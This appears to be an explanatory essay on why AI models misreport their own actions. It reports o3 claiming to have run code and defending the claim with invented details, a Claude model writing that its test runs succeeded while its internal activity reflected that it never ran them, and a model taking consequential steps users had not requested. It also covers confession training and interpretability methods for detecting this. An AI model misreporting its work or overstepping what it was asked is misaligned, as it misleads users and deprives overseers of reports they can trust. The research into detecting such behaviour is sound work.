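People who confabulate after a brain injury feel sure that they are right and strongly resist correction, according to *Effectiveness of a neuropsychological treatment for confabulations after brain injury*. OpenAI's o3 sometimes behaved similarly. In April 2025 Transluce, an independent research group, reported that a pre-release version of o3 often claimed to have run code when it had no tool to do so. When users questioned this, it defended the claim with more invented details, including a laptop on which it had supposedly run the code.

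Transluce suggested a partial explanation that makes o3's false reports look less deliberate. The model's reasoning from earlier turns was no longer in its context window, so when a user asked how it had found an answer, it had to make up an account or admit that it no longer had that information. But the missing reasoning can't explain why o3 claimed to have run code in the first place.

Claude often backs down quickly when questioned. In the therealjhuber session, Opus 4.8 searched two files and then admitted that it had made up the attack. This differs from clinical confabulation, but it doesn't show that Claude had lied, because the question prompted Claude to check and it may have discovered the truth only then. Models also tend to agree with a user who sounds suspicious, so an admission can be false.

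OpenAI has measured false admissions. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) introduces an experimental method that trains a model to report when it has broken an instruction or taken an unintended shortcut. *Teaching Models to Tell the Truth* gives results from five tests of hallucination:

| What the model did | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| Hallucinated and admitted it | 39.2% |
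| Hallucinated and didn't admit it | 2.9% |
| Didn't hallucinate and didn't confess | 42.2% |
| Didn't hallucinate but confessed anyway | 11.0% |

(The published shares add up to 95.3%.)

A version of GPT-5 that OpenAI had trained to confess admitted about 93% of its hallucinations (39.2 of every 42.1), but about 22% of its confessions were false (11 of every 50.2). A confession from this model was therefore a useful warning but poor proof. Models also won't confess to conduct they don't know is wrong, so a model that doesn't confess may still be confused.

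It is better to question Claude before it answers. A tester could make 20 copies of the conversation just before the summary and ask Claude in each one whether the conversation contains the article's text. If Claude correctly answers "no" in 19 of them but writes "I've read the article" in the original conversation, it would be hard to maintain that Claude couldn't tell the text was missing. But the question draws Claude's attention to the missing text, so the test would show what Claude can work out when asked, not necessarily what it had registered while writing the summary.

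### Readings of Mythos 5.1's internal activity

Researchers can examine the model's internal activity instead of asking it questions. For the Mythos 5.1 card, Anthropic used a natural language autoencoder, a tool that describes the model's activity at one token in ordinary words. A Claude-based investigator used these descriptions to find places where a model's internal activity seemed to differ from what it wrote. Claude then grouped the findings, and people reviewed the groups.

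The most relevant example is from a chat about a browser game. The model had no tool for running code, but it rewrote the computer opponent, offered two versions, and reported in its testing notes, "in my runs v2 wins decisively". Descriptions of the model's internal activity at those words included "never actually ran it in the session" and "inventing a narrative of having run the experiment". Anthropic calls this "fabrication awareness", and the example is the best published evidence that a Claude model can misreport its own actions while its internal activity reflects the truth.

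Anthropic's list also includes cases in which the model treated a caveat as important but left it out of its reply. Claude might likewise fail to mention that it had received only three pages of a file, though Anthropic gives no example of that kind. In other cases, the model took a consequential step the user had not asked for, and its internal activity represented the user as having approved it. This looks much more like confabulation, because the false approval appears in the internal activity as well as in the behavior. The same investigation found both patterns, so it would be a mistake to expect one diagnosis for every false claim Claude makes.

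These readings have serious limits. The descriptions come from a trained model that can make mistakes, and they may also describe information that is present in the activity but doesn't affect the reply. Anthropic doesn't report altering the activity to see whether the model would then stop inventing its test runs. Until someone does that, the word "awareness" slightly overstates the evidence.

The examples also can't show how often this happens, because Anthropic looked at transcripts that its monitoring had already flagged as concerning. Most of the transcripts and all of the readings came from an early snapshot of Mythos 5.1, so the released model may behave differently. Anthropic writes that the patterns match those in earlier models and that it found no sign of significant misalignment in them.

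The game involved a missing tool rather than a missing page. Applying the same method to the Larkmouth link would mean taking readings at the words "The article reports" in two sets of conversations, one with the article and one without. If the descriptions from the set without the article mentioned inventing or guessing, Claude would be presenting as a report something its own activity represented as made up. If the descriptions from both sets mentioned summarizing a news story, confusion would be the better explanation.
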